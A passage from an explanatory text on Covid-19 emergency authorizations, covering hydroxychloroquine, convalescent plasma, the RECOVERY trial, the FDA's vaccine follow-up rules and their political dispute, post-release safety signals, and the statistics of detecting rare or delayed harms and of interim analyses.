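The FDA could have found one flaw in the evidence without studying any more patients. The laboratory experiments measured the concentration of drug in the fluid around infected cells that would stop the virus. Researchers had compared that concentration with the much higher one that builds up in the lungs, where cells absorb the drug. In May the agency's pharmacologists made a fairer comparison, using only the drug that would be free in the lungs, and found that the authorized doses were far too low to stop the virus. A high enough dose would have been too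 toxic. The drug might still have helped by calming the immune system, so only a trial could show whether it worked.

RECOVERY's investigators announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths. *Current COVID-19 treatments* gives the final figures: 27.0 percent of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0 percent of the 3,155 who received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out a cut in deaths of more than about 3 percent. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. BioCentury points out that the agency had first raised safety concerns more than six weeks earlier. Even so, the revocation took much less time than the 30-month dispute over Makena.

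Nobody knows how many patients took the drug under the authorization. In its memo explaining the revocation, the FDA estimated that the stockpile had sent 2.4 million week-long courses to state and local authorities by 22 May, but it could not say how many had reached hospitals. Doctors were supposed to report every patient's outcome online. By 26 May the government had reports on 1,763 patients. Nearly a third of them had died, but without a comparison group the agency could not tell whether the drug had helped, harmed or had no effect.

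*Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry* covers 13,957 Covid patients at 85 American hospitals. Of those admitted in March and April 2020, 55 percent received hydroxychloroquine, compared with 5 percent of those admitted in May and June. Most doctors had therefore stopped using it before the FDA revoked the authorization.

It is harder to say how much the authorization increased use. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* reports that prescriptions outside trials soared afterwards, but so did the number of Covid patients. In a larger set of records, *Evolution of Treatment Patterns for Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Zalocusky, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients on the drug peaked in the week beginning 23 March, when the authorization was in force for at most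 two days. Doctors could already prescribe ordinary supplies of hydroxychloroquine for Covid, because the FDA had approved it for other diseases.

The lack of a comparison group also made the drug's harms hard to judge. By early May the FDA had 109 reports of serious heart problems in people taking the drugs for Covid, 25 of them fatal. It could not calculate a rate without knowing how many people had taken the drugs, and most of the patients in the reports had also taken other medicines that affect heart rhythm. In RECOVERY, new major rhythm problems were no more common on hydroxychloroquine than on usual care, although slightly more patients in the hydroxychloroquine group died of heart problems.

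### Convalescent plasma

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, carries antibodies after an infection. For more than a century, doctors have given plasma from recovered patients to sick ones. In 2020 the Mayo Clinic ran a national FDA-sponsored programme that supplied plasma to Covid patients outside trials. More than 70,000 people had received it by late August, according to FDAnews' *FDA Issues EUA for Convalescent Plasma as COVID-19 Treatment*.

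Everyone in the programme got plasma, so researchers could only compare some treated patients with others. Patients who got plasma soon after diagnosis died less often than those who got it later, and plasma with more antibodies seemed to work better. Michigan Public (2020) raised a problem with the first comparison. If more of the promptly treated patients had fallen ill in recent months, they might have done better because hospitals had become better at treating Covid.

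The FDA authorized plasma on 23 August. Days earlier, the authorization had reportedly been on hold because senior government scientists doubted the evidence (Taylor, *FDA grants emergency authorization to COVID-19 convalescent plasma*, 2020). At the White House announcement, the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma improved survival by 35 percent and compared this to saving 35 of every 100 patients. The figure was a relative reduction in deaths, and it applied only to the patients who seemed to benefit most. Critics cited by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, pointed to death rates of 8.7 and 11.9 percent in the Mayo data, a difference of about three patients in 100. Even a 35 percent cut in a death rate of 12 percent would save only about four in 100. Hahn soon apologized and called the criticism "entirely justified" (PBS, *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma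 effect on coronavirus*, 2020).

Saving three patients in 100 would still have been a major advance, so the misstatement alone did not make the authorization wrong. The more serious problem was that plasma might not have caused any of the difference. RECOVERY tested this by randomly assigning 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care between May 2020 and January 2021. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that 24 percent died in each group, which rules out a cut in deaths of more than about 7 percent. Weak plasma probably does not explain the result, because the plasma had to pass a stricter antibody test than the one the FDA used to define high-strength plasma. But half the patients had been ill for at least nine days, and plasma might still help people who receive it earlier.

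Ten smaller trials with a total of 1,495 patients had suggested that plasma cut deaths by 23 percent, though the result was not statistically significant. Adding RECOVERY's results reduced the estimate to 2 percent. More than 100,000 Americans had received plasma through the Mayo programme. If the programme had randomized about a sixth of its first 70,000 patients, it would have matched the size of RECOVERY's plasma trial.

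### The RECOVERY trial

The University of Oxford ran RECOVERY in 176 hospital organizations of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The trial required little work from hospital staff. A doctor obtained the patient's consent and entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several treatments. Doctors could exclude from the random assignment any treatment that the patient clearly needed or could not safely take. Staff filled in one follow-up form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days, and the investigators got further information from routine health records.

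Patients and doctors in RECOVERY knew who was getting which treatment. That would be a serious weakness in a trial of pain or tiredness, but the main endpoint was death within 28 days, which is hard to misjudge. Testing several treatments at once let the investigators compare more than one of them with some of the same usual-care patients.

The trial's most important early result was for dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation. Many guidelines advised against steroids for Covid, yet in some groups of patients as many as half received them. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report the final results for 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone and 4,321 who got usual care. In the table, a rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths on dexamethasone. The ratios are adjusted for age because the patients assigned to the drug happened to be slightly older.

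| Breathing support at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

Dexamethasone helped the sickest patients most and may have harmed those who did not need oxygen. Calzetta, Aiello and colleagues (2021), in *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, calculate that it prevented one death for about every eight patients on ventilators. The trial investigators announced the result on 16 June 2020, a day after the FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization. Dexamethasone was already an approved drug, so American doctors could prescribe it immediately without an emergency use authorization.

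### Whether urgency forces weak evidence

RECOVERY randomized its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days before the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine. It reported on the drug eleven weeks after randomizing that patient, so good evidence arrived in about the time the FDA took to issue and revoke the authorization. Harrington had argued during the AIDS epidemic that a very large trial could measure deaths quickly enough to make a surrogate unnecessary. This approach works especially well for Covid-19 because patients who die in hospital usually do so within weeks.

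Some patients in a randomized trial miss out on a drug that might work. In the example of the drug with a one in ten chance of working, treating everyone saves a net three lives per 1,000 patients on average. A trial that gives the drug to only half of 6,000 patients saves nine fewer lives on average than treating them all. If the trial reaches the right answer, doctors can then use the drug only if it works, which raises the average to 4.8 lives saved per 1,000. This makes up for the nine lives after another 5,000 patients. In a pandemic, that many people can enter hospital within days.

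The EUA law allows the FDA to wait for good evidence. In May 2020 the agency authorized the antiviral remdesivir based on early results from a randomized, placebo-controlled trial, and it gave the drug regular approval that October. Horby and colleagues accepted in their dexamethasone paper that remdesivir shortened recovery, although nobody had shown that it reduced deaths. In *Examining Our Covid-19 Response*, Marks (2021) told Congress that the FDA had also based its authorizations of the first three Covid vaccines on randomized trials with more than 30,000 participants each.

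One objection is that few countries could have run RECOVERY. The trial could draw on a national health service and a severe epidemic, and its investigators estimated that they needed about 6,000 patients to reliably detect whether dexamethasone cut deaths by a fifth. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* cites an editorial that credits the NHS with the trial's fast enrolment.

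The United States had plenty of patients, however. The 85 hospitals in the American registry gave hydroxychloroquine to 5,167 people, more than three times as many as RECOVERY assigned to it. The argument about the health service is stronger, because American hospitals had no comparable national organization. But the Mayo programme shows that they could sign up tens of thousands of patients under a common plan if it was simple. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial, which also used death as its main endpoint, had recruited more than 3,500 patients in 35 countries by early June 2020. It recruited much more slowly than RECOVERY, but it shows that such a trial can run without a single national health service.

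The case for relying on weak evidence is stronger in emergencies with few patients or little time. After an anthrax attack, for example, officials might have to hand out drugs within hours, before even a well-organized trial could show whether they work.

### Whether wide access slowed the trials

Widespread use outside trials may also have slowed enrolment in American trials, as it often does after accelerated approval. ORCHID, a blinded, placebo-controlled trial of hydroxychloroquine run by the US National Institutes of Health, had enrolled just over 400 patients by mid-June, a small fraction of the number taking the drug outside trials. When the FDA authorized plasma, about 15 randomized trials of it were under way in the United States, and The Hospitalist's *Convalescent plasma actions spark trial recruitment* questioned whether severely ill patients would still join them.

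These figures do not prove that access was the cause. ORCHID's placebo and blinding made it harder to run than RECOVERY. Trials also competed with one another, since about one in five of the nearly 700 Covid trials that began in early 2020 tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine. The Mayo programme was giving out plasma on a large scale well before the FDA authorized the treatment.

The hydroxychloroquine authorization gave hospitals little reason to join a trial. It was meant for patients who could not enter one, which included every patient at a hospital without a trial. Britain seems to have kept plasma largely within trials. Of the 5,763 patients assigned to usual care in RECOVERY's plasma comparison, only 17 received plasma.

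## Emergency authorization of Covid-19 vaccines

The FDA authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines under the same emergency law as hydroxychloroquine and plasma, but on far better evidence. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began work on their vaccine on 10 January 2020, when Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorized it eleven months later, after a randomized trial with more than 43,000 participants. Companies saved much of the time by doing in parallel what they normally do in sequence. The rest came partly from shorter safety follow-up. The FDA usually wants at least six months of follow-up before it approves a vaccine, but it accepted a median of two months for these.

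### What Operation Warp Speed ran in parallel

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They backed six vaccines using several technologies, so that one failure would not end the whole effort.

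The most expensive overlap was between manufacturing and trials. A company normally waits for good trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, since the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. This time companies made doses while the trials were still running, and in some cases the government took on the financial risk. Even so, by the end of January 2021 they had released only 63.7 million doses, about a third of the number due by the end of March. Factories, materials and trained staff were in short supply.

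The trial phases overlapped too. Every company that had reached phase III by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase I, although all six first collected safety and antibody results from a small number of volunteers. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing phase II data before starting phase III, instead of the usual six months. At least half of the companies began testing in people before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. Companies also sent the FDA finished parts of their data before the rest was ready, a practice called rolling review.

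| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines | How it saved time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | Some ran alongside human trials | Overlap |
| Trial phases | Mostly in sequence | Phase III began before phase I ended | Overlap |
| Bulk manufacturing | After good results | During the trials | Overlap |
| Finding the lowest effective dose | Before phase III | One company left it for later | Postponement |
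| Safety follow-up before release | At least six months | Median of two months | Truncation |

Because the trial phases overlapped, tens of thousands of volunteers received vaccines that had first been given to people only a few months earlier. One company also put off the question of how much vaccine people needed. It chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working, recognizing that this might be more than necessary. If half the dose would have worked as well, each batch could have protected twice as many people while doses were scarce.

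### Why two months

The FDA asked for much stronger evidence than the emergency law required because it expected to give the vaccines to millions of healthy people, many of whom would never have become seriously ill with Covid. It wanted a phase III trial showing at least 50 percent efficacy, meaning that vaccinated people fell ill no more than half as often as people on placebo. The trial also had to be large enough to give 95 percent confidence that the true efficacy was at least 30 percent. According to Pharmaceutical Executive, the guidance also called for safety data on more than 3,000 vaccine recipients and at least five severe cases of Covid in the placebo group. There was a fear that a vaccine might make the disease worse, and reviewers could check this only if some people in the trial became very ill.

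The most contested requirement was that at least half of the participants had been in the trial for two months after their last dose. Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, the deputy head and head of the FDA's vaccine office, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020) that harms plausibly linked to vaccines generally start within six weeks, and that two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre above their office, said the harms he had in mind included Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and inflammation of the spinal cord or blood vessels (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

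The second reason concerned efficacy. The antibodies that appear first after vaccination peak within two to four weeks. If protection depended on them, a trial that stopped at one month could find high efficacy just before the vaccine stopped working. This was a realistic worry because natural immunity to other coronaviruses is short-lived. A substantial loss of protection might start to show in the second month, so Krause and Gruber called two months the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would not be very brief.

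They admitted there was a case for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used technologies that no licensed vaccine had used before. The six-week figure came from experience with older vaccines, and nobody could be sure it would hold for new ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) had proposed three months of efficacy data. The two main trials of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, followed participants for medians of 3.1 and 3.9 years. But waiting six months would have pushed Pfizer's application from November 2020 to about March 2021, in the middle of a pandemic that had killed almost 450,000 Americans by early February.

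### The White House objects

In the summer of 2020, the FDA settled on two months and informally told manufacturers while they were designing their trials. In September it sent the formal guidance to the White House for clearance. By then it was increasingly clear that the rule would delay any authorization until after the presidential election on 3 November. President Trump had repeatedly called for a vaccine before that date.

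The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, then under Democratic control, reconstructed the dispute in 2022 from internal messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner. Hahn said that officials at the White House and the health department, including the president's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected to the two months of follow-up and asked for changes. He refused because he thought the guidance should stay scientific and that news of any change would leak and reduce confidence in the vaccines. On 23 September, Meadows reportedly told him that the White House would not clear the guidance because it would delay authorization. That evening, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

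The FDA got around the block by publishing the rule in the briefing papers it had to prepare for its outside advisers, who were due to discuss Covid vaccines on 22 October. It posted the papers on 6 October, with an appendix summarizing the advice it had already given to manufacturers, including the two months of follow-up. Hahn told the White House in advance but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved. Trump responded on Twitter by calling the rule "another political hit job", according to AP's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022).

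The president was right that the rule would prevent a vaccine from being authorized before the election. Pfizer's first volunteers joined its large trial on 27 July and got their second dose three weeks later, so even they would not complete two months of follow-up until mid-October. But the FDA had chosen the period before the public fight began, and the WHO's draft was stricter. The drug companies, which stood to gain most from an early release, did not want a weaker rule. Nine of them had pledged in September to wait for phase III results. The industry's two main trade groups backed the FDA, as did the scientific head of Operation Warp Speed. A company selling a vaccine to healthy people needs them to trust it, and an authorization that looked political could have lost it more customers than a few weeks' delay.

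### The Pfizer-BioNTech trial

Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived set of instructions that the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein. The immune system then learns to recognize the protein. In the trial, 21,720 people aged 16 or older received the vaccine and 21,728 received salt water. Everyone was due two injections three weeks apart. The researchers waited for participants to catch the virus in everyday life, tested those with symptoms, and counted cases that began at least seven days after the second dose.

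A trial like this reaches its result after a set number of cases, so it finishes sooner when the virus is spreading quickly. The plan allowed early analyses at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the vaccine had to show 76.9 percent efficacy at the first and 58.8 percent at the last. With two groups of equal size, no more than 6 of the first 32 cases, or 35 of the first 120, could be in the vaccine group. The required efficacy was higher at the start because a lopsided split is more likely to arise by chance when there are few cases.

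Some outside experts thought 32 cases were too few, and several other vaccine trials planned their first analysis at about 50. After talks with the FDA, Pfizer dropped the 32-case analysis and agreed to wait for at least 62. Fortune (2020) reports that the company stopped testing participants' samples for the virus during those talks. When it started again, 94 cases had built up. The trial's independent monitoring committee analysed them on 8 November, five days after the election, and Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the next day that the vaccine appeared to work.

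Trump alleged that the announcement had been held back to hurt him. Pausing the tests probably did delay the result, since Pfizer would otherwise have found its 62nd case sooner. But *Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed* (2020), from FactCheck.org, found no indication that the company had changed its plan for political reasons. The timing of the result also did not affect when Pfizer could apply. The company had said in mid-October that it would have enough safety data in the third week of November, and it filed on 20 November. An earlier result would have given the president good news before the election, but the vaccine would still not have been authorized by then.

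Pfizer (2020) announced the final efficacy result on 18 November, based on 170 cases.

| | Vaccine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main efficacy analysis | 18,198 | 18,325 |
| Covid cases from seven days after the second dose | 8 | 162 |
| Severe Covid cases at any time after the first dose | 1 | 9 |
| People followed for safety for a median of two months | 18,801 | 18,785 |

The groups were almost the same size, so efficacy is roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true figure, ran from 90.3 to 97.6 percent. Even the bottom of that range was far above the FDA's minimum. Fewer than 1 percent of people on placebo caught Covid during the analysis, so the result rests on few illnesses, but chance could not plausibly explain such an extreme split between the groups.

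Serious medical problems of any kind were about equally common in the two groups, at 0.6 percent on the vaccine and 0.5 percent on placebo. The trial had little power to detect rare harms. For a harm that affects one person in 10,000, it had about an 83 percent chance of including even one case. When it announced the authorization, the FDA said it did not yet know how long protection would last or whether the vaccine stopped people from passing on the virus.

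The FDA's advisers met in public on 10 December, and the agency authorized the vaccine the next day. Britain had authorized it first, on 2 December, and RAPS reports that authorizations there and in three other countries added to the pressure on the FDA to finish. Meadows phoned Hahn on 11 December and, according to press reports, demanded his resignation if the FDA did not act by the end of the day. The call probably changed little, since the agency had told Meadows the night before that it would authorize the vaccine.

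### Vaccinating the placebo group

Pfizer had planned to follow the vaccine and placebo groups for two years. Once the FDA authorized the vaccine, about 22,000 people on placebo had a strong reason to want it. Krause and Gruber had argued in October that an authorization should not by itself require a company to tell participants which injection they had received or to vaccinate the placebo group at once. Keeping the groups apart would show how long protection lasted and reveal any later harms. It would also help researchers judge other vaccines, some of which might be better.

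The argument for vaccinating the placebo group was ethical. These volunteers had taken a risk to help prove that the vaccine worked, and it seemed wrong to leave them unprotected while their neighbours got it. Keeping them on placebo was also impractical, because anyone who became eligible could leave the trial and get vaccinated elsewhere. Some statisticians proposed a compromise called a blinded crossover. Everyone would get a second round of injections. Those who had started on placebo would get the vaccine and those who had started on the vaccine would get placebo, without anyone knowing which was which. Researchers would lose the comparison with unvaccinated people, but they could still measure whether protection faded by comparing people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late.

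Starting in December 2020, Pfizer instead let participants learn which group they were in once they became eligible for vaccination under local rules, and offered the vaccine to those on placebo. By mid-March 2021 most of the placebo group had been vaccinated. Only 8 percent of the vaccine group and 6 percent of the placebo group had completed six months of blinded follow-up after their second dose. The trial had collected about a seventh of the blinded observation time that two years would have provided. The review article *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* concludes that vaccinating the placebo groups made a long-term double-blind study of immunity impossible.

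The shortened comparison still showed that protection was fading.

| Time since second dose | Efficacy against Covid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days to two months | 96.2% | 93.3 to 98.1 |
| Two to four months | 90.1% | 86.6 to 92.9 |
| Four months or more | 83.7% | 74.7 to 89.9 |

The two-month rule excluded any vaccine that stopped working almost at once, but two months was too short to detect this slower decline. Protection against severe disease declined less, with one severe case in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group.

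By the summer of 2021, governments had to decide whether to offer everyone a third dose, and the trial could no longer compare vaccinated people with a placebo group. Krause (2024), in *Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D*, told Congress that the FDA's advisers instead heard data from Israel, where people who got boosters appeared to do much better. Later analysis showed that those people had been healthier to begin with, which made the boosters look more effective than they were. Keeping the original placebo group would have given officials a much better idea of how urgently people needed boosters, though it would not have tested boosters directly.

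### What monitoring found after release

The FDA required Pfizer and vaccination providers to report serious medical problems after vaccination to a national database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. These reports alone cannot show that a vaccine caused a problem, because millions of vaccinated people will fall ill by coincidence. Officials look for problems that are reported more often than expected, then check them against medical records.

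The first finding, within weeks, was that some people had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Early rates for the two mRNA vaccines were 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The trials had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. More than 70 percent of cases began within 15 minutes of vaccination, so clinics could observe people after the injection and treat them on the spot.

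Two later findings were more serious, and officials took very different amounts of time to act on them.

| | Clotting with low platelets | Heart inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Johnson & Johnson | Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna |
| First US authorization | 27 February 2021 | 11 December 2020 |
| Official action | Pause on 13 April 2021 | Warning on 25 June 2021 |
| Time from release to action | 45 days | 196 days |
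| US doses given by then | About 7 million | About 300 million |
| Early rate in a high-risk group | 7 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 | 41 per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 |

Johnson & Johnson's vaccine uses a harmless virus to carry its instructions into cells. In April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six women developed blood clots in the brain together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The combination is so unusual that six cases caused alarm. European regulators had found it the month before in people who received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The pause let the agencies warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

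Ten days later, after finding 15 cases among about 8 million doses, they lifted the pause and added a warning. At that rate, the vaccine was still likely to prevent many more deaths than it caused. But Americans could choose the mRNA vaccines, which did not carry this risk. In May 2022, after the count reached 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another. The agencies had spotted the danger in six weeks but took more than a year to impose a lasting limit.

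Heart inflammation, or myocarditis, was harder to recognize because viruses and other causes also produce it in young men. The rollout further delayed its detection, because older people and health workers were vaccinated first and most young men had to wait until the spring of 2021. Israeli officials disclosed in April that they were investigating cases, and a CDC advisory group noted reports in the United States in mid-May. The FDA added its warning about two months after the Israeli disclosure. Most patients recovered quickly, though nearly all the confirmed early cases in people under 30 had required hospital care. A later CDC study found the highest rate in boys aged 16 and 17, at about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine.

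The CDC estimated in mid-2021 that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent about 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid over four months, and cause about 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. These figures favoured vaccination, but the balance depended on how much virus was circulating. They were also averages over a wide age range, in which a healthy boy of 16 had a higher risk from the vaccine and a lower risk from Covid than a man of 29. That autumn, several Nordic countries steered young men away from Moderna's vaccine because it seemed to carry a higher risk of myocarditis.

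Both harms are consistent with the six-week argument. The myocarditis cases typically began within days of the second dose, and the clots within about two weeks. Pfizer's trial had no reported cases of myocarditis at two months or at six. Following the same volunteers for longer would not have revealed the problem, because the trial included too few young men.

### From authorization to regular approval

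Pfizer finished applying for regular approval on 16 May 2021, with about six months of follow-up. Its original trial was still running, so it did not need to recruit patients for a new one, whereas many sponsors must do so after accelerated approval. The FDA had until January 2022 to decide. Gruber and Krause first aimed for mid-October and then offered 15 September, a date that would have left no time for the agency to run its own laboratory tests of the vaccine. Such tests are common for new vaccines but not required.

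In July Marks and the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, put Marks in charge of the review instead. They pointed to rising cases from the Delta variant, said that hesitant people would be more willing to take an approved vaccine, and believed that states could not require an unapproved one. The FDA approved the vaccine on 23 August, and the Defense Department and New York State announced mandates the same day. Krause, who lost the dispute, thinks the review was rushed to allow mandates, probably under pressure from outside the agency.

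The change saved 23 days compared with the September date. The reviewers already had strong evidence that the vaccine worked, so a little more time was unlikely to change that conclusion. The risk of myocarditis was less settled, and the FDA required Pfizer to keep studying it after approval. The faster schedule also left no time for a public meeting of outside advisers, and the agency did not publish a summary of its review until November. A meeting and an earlier summary would have been useful for persuading the hesitant people the early approval was supposed to reach.

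The conversion to regular approval took about eight months from the first authorization, compared with a median of more than three years for drugs with accelerated approval. Moderna's vaccine followed in January 2022. Johnson & Johnson's never received regular approval, and the FDA revoked its authorization in June 2023 at the company's request. The federal public health emergency had ended the month before, but the vaccine authorizations rested on a separate declaration and stayed in force. The FDA revoked the remaining ones in August 2025, more than four and a half years after it issued the first. Pfizer's vaccine had regular approval only for people aged five and over, so younger children lost access to it.

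## What a short observation period misses, and when early release is still worth it

Pfizer's vaccine trial missed the risk of heart inflammation because it included too few young men, and longer follow-up would not have revealed it. Other harms are common but slow to appear, and only longer follow-up can detect them.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose a product harms each user with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a trial of n people contains no case at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the highest p that could still plausibly produce a trial without a case, and the usual cutoff for "plausibly" is 5 percent:

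(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if none of n people had a particular harm, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3 in n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Pfizer's trial followed 18,801 vaccinated people, so the limit for a harm that none of them had is about 1 in 6,300. The 95 percent is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a version of the formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99 percent, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to about 1 in 4,100.

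Even at a rate of 1 in 6,300, a product taken by 100 million people would harm about 16,000 of them. Conversely, if we know the rate of a harm, we can calculate how likely a group of 18,801 is to include at least one case.

| True rate of the harm | Expected cases among 18,801 people | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.94 | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 | 17% |
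| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

To have a 95 percent chance of including a case of the 1-in-100,000 harm, the trial would need about 300,000 vaccinated people.

Even then, someone has to recognize that the vaccine caused the case. Suppose the harm is an illness that 1 in 5,000 people get in any two months anyway, and the vaccine causes it in another 1 in 20,000. Researchers should expect about 3.8 cases in the placebo group and 4.7 in the vaccine group. The vaccine has probably hurt someone, but a split of four cases to five is indistinguishable from chance. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group.

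A harm is easier to spot when it almost never occurs without the treatment, so six cases of clotting with low platelets were enough to halt Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. But the rate can't be estimated precisely from a single case, since one case among 18,801 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 740,000 to 1 in 3,400.

The limit is also much weaker for any subgroup. Suppose 2,000 of the vaccinated people were young men. If none of them developed heart inflammation, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 1 in 670. At the early US rate of 41 cases per million second doses, the chance of seeing even one case among them would be about 8 percent.

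The rule gives an upper limit, but people sometimes misuse it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that encourages something close to this. When a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale, companies use the rule to assign it a frequency. If none of the 300 patients in the trials had the side effect, the assigned frequency is 1 in 100, even if the true frequency is 1 in a million.

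### Harms that take time to appear

When researchers report no serious side effects in a trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for how long they were studied.

Suppose a drug eventually harms 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it. No cases begin in the first six months, and then they begin at an even rate over the following year. If F(t) is the share of cases that have begun by month t, the expected number of cases in a trial is:

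people × 1/1,000 × F(t)

| People watched | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At two months F is zero, so a larger trial still finds nothing. A trial of 20,000 people that runs for a year finds more than one of two million that stops at six months.

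Real harms rarely have such a sharp starting point, so a huge trial might catch a few early cases, but researchers could not tell from them how common the harm is. Suppose two people out of 20,000 fall ill within two months. The harm could affect 1 in 10,000 people, with every case already visible, or it could affect 1 in 800 and take two years to appear on average, with only 8 percent of cases visible so far. Researchers can't tell which is true without knowing F, and they can't know F for a new harm until they have waited.

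The FDA's two-month rule for Covid vaccines rested on a claim about F, that harms generally begin within six weeks. Krause and Gruber support it by citing the table of injuries that the federal vaccine compensation programme uses. The table is reasonable evidence, but it is biased toward fast harms, because an illness that starts a week after an injection is far easier to link to the injection than one that starts three years later. The claim is more believable for a vaccine, which people take once or twice, than for a pill they take every day for years.

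Because the median time in the trial was two months, about half of the 18,801 participants had been observed for less than that. Only about 9,400 had been observed long enough to show a harm that begins at the end of the second month, so the limit for that harm is about 1 in 3,100.

Delay matters even more when the number of users is growing. Suppose a company releases the drug in the example to 20,000 people and doubles the number every month because it has seen no harm. After six months, 1.28 million people have taken the drug. About 1,280 of them will be harmed, but the company hasn't seen any cases yet.

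### Looking at the results early

Researchers can also save time with an interim analysis, which means checking the results partway through and stopping if the answer looks clear. An independent committee usually does this so that the people running the trial stay blinded. If the drug works, patients on placebo get it sooner, and if it is killing people, as the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST were, the trial can stop.

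Each look at the data is another chance for a false positive. If a drug does nothing, one test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology* reports that 20 tests on accumulating data raise this to 25 percent. Twenty separate trials would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. The chance is lower with repeated looks because each look includes all the data from the previous one, so the results tend to move together. Five evenly spaced looks give about a 14 percent chance.

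Statisticians correct for this with a spending rule. Before the trial, they decide how much of the 5 percent chance of a false positive they may use by the time a given share of the data is in. The table shows the threshold that the p-value must fall below at each of five looks under two common schemes, both of which keep the total at 5 percent.

| Share of the data collected | Same threshold every time | Strict at first |
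|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The second scheme allows a trial to stop early only if the result is overwhelming, and its final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without interim looks at the data. The first scheme makes stopping early much easier, but a trial that runs to the end needs stronger evidence than it would have needed without those looks.

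A spending rule controls how often a useless drug passes, but it doesn't correct the estimated benefit of a useful one, which tends to be too high in trials that stop early for benefit. Suppose a drug adds three months of life, and the sponsor plans one look at the halfway point, where the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 months. The trial will stop if the estimate is at least 2.8 standard errors above zero, or 4.2 months. About a fifth of such trials will have enough good luck to stop early, and the rest will continue. Every trial that stops early will report a benefit at least 40 percent too large, and their average will be about five months.

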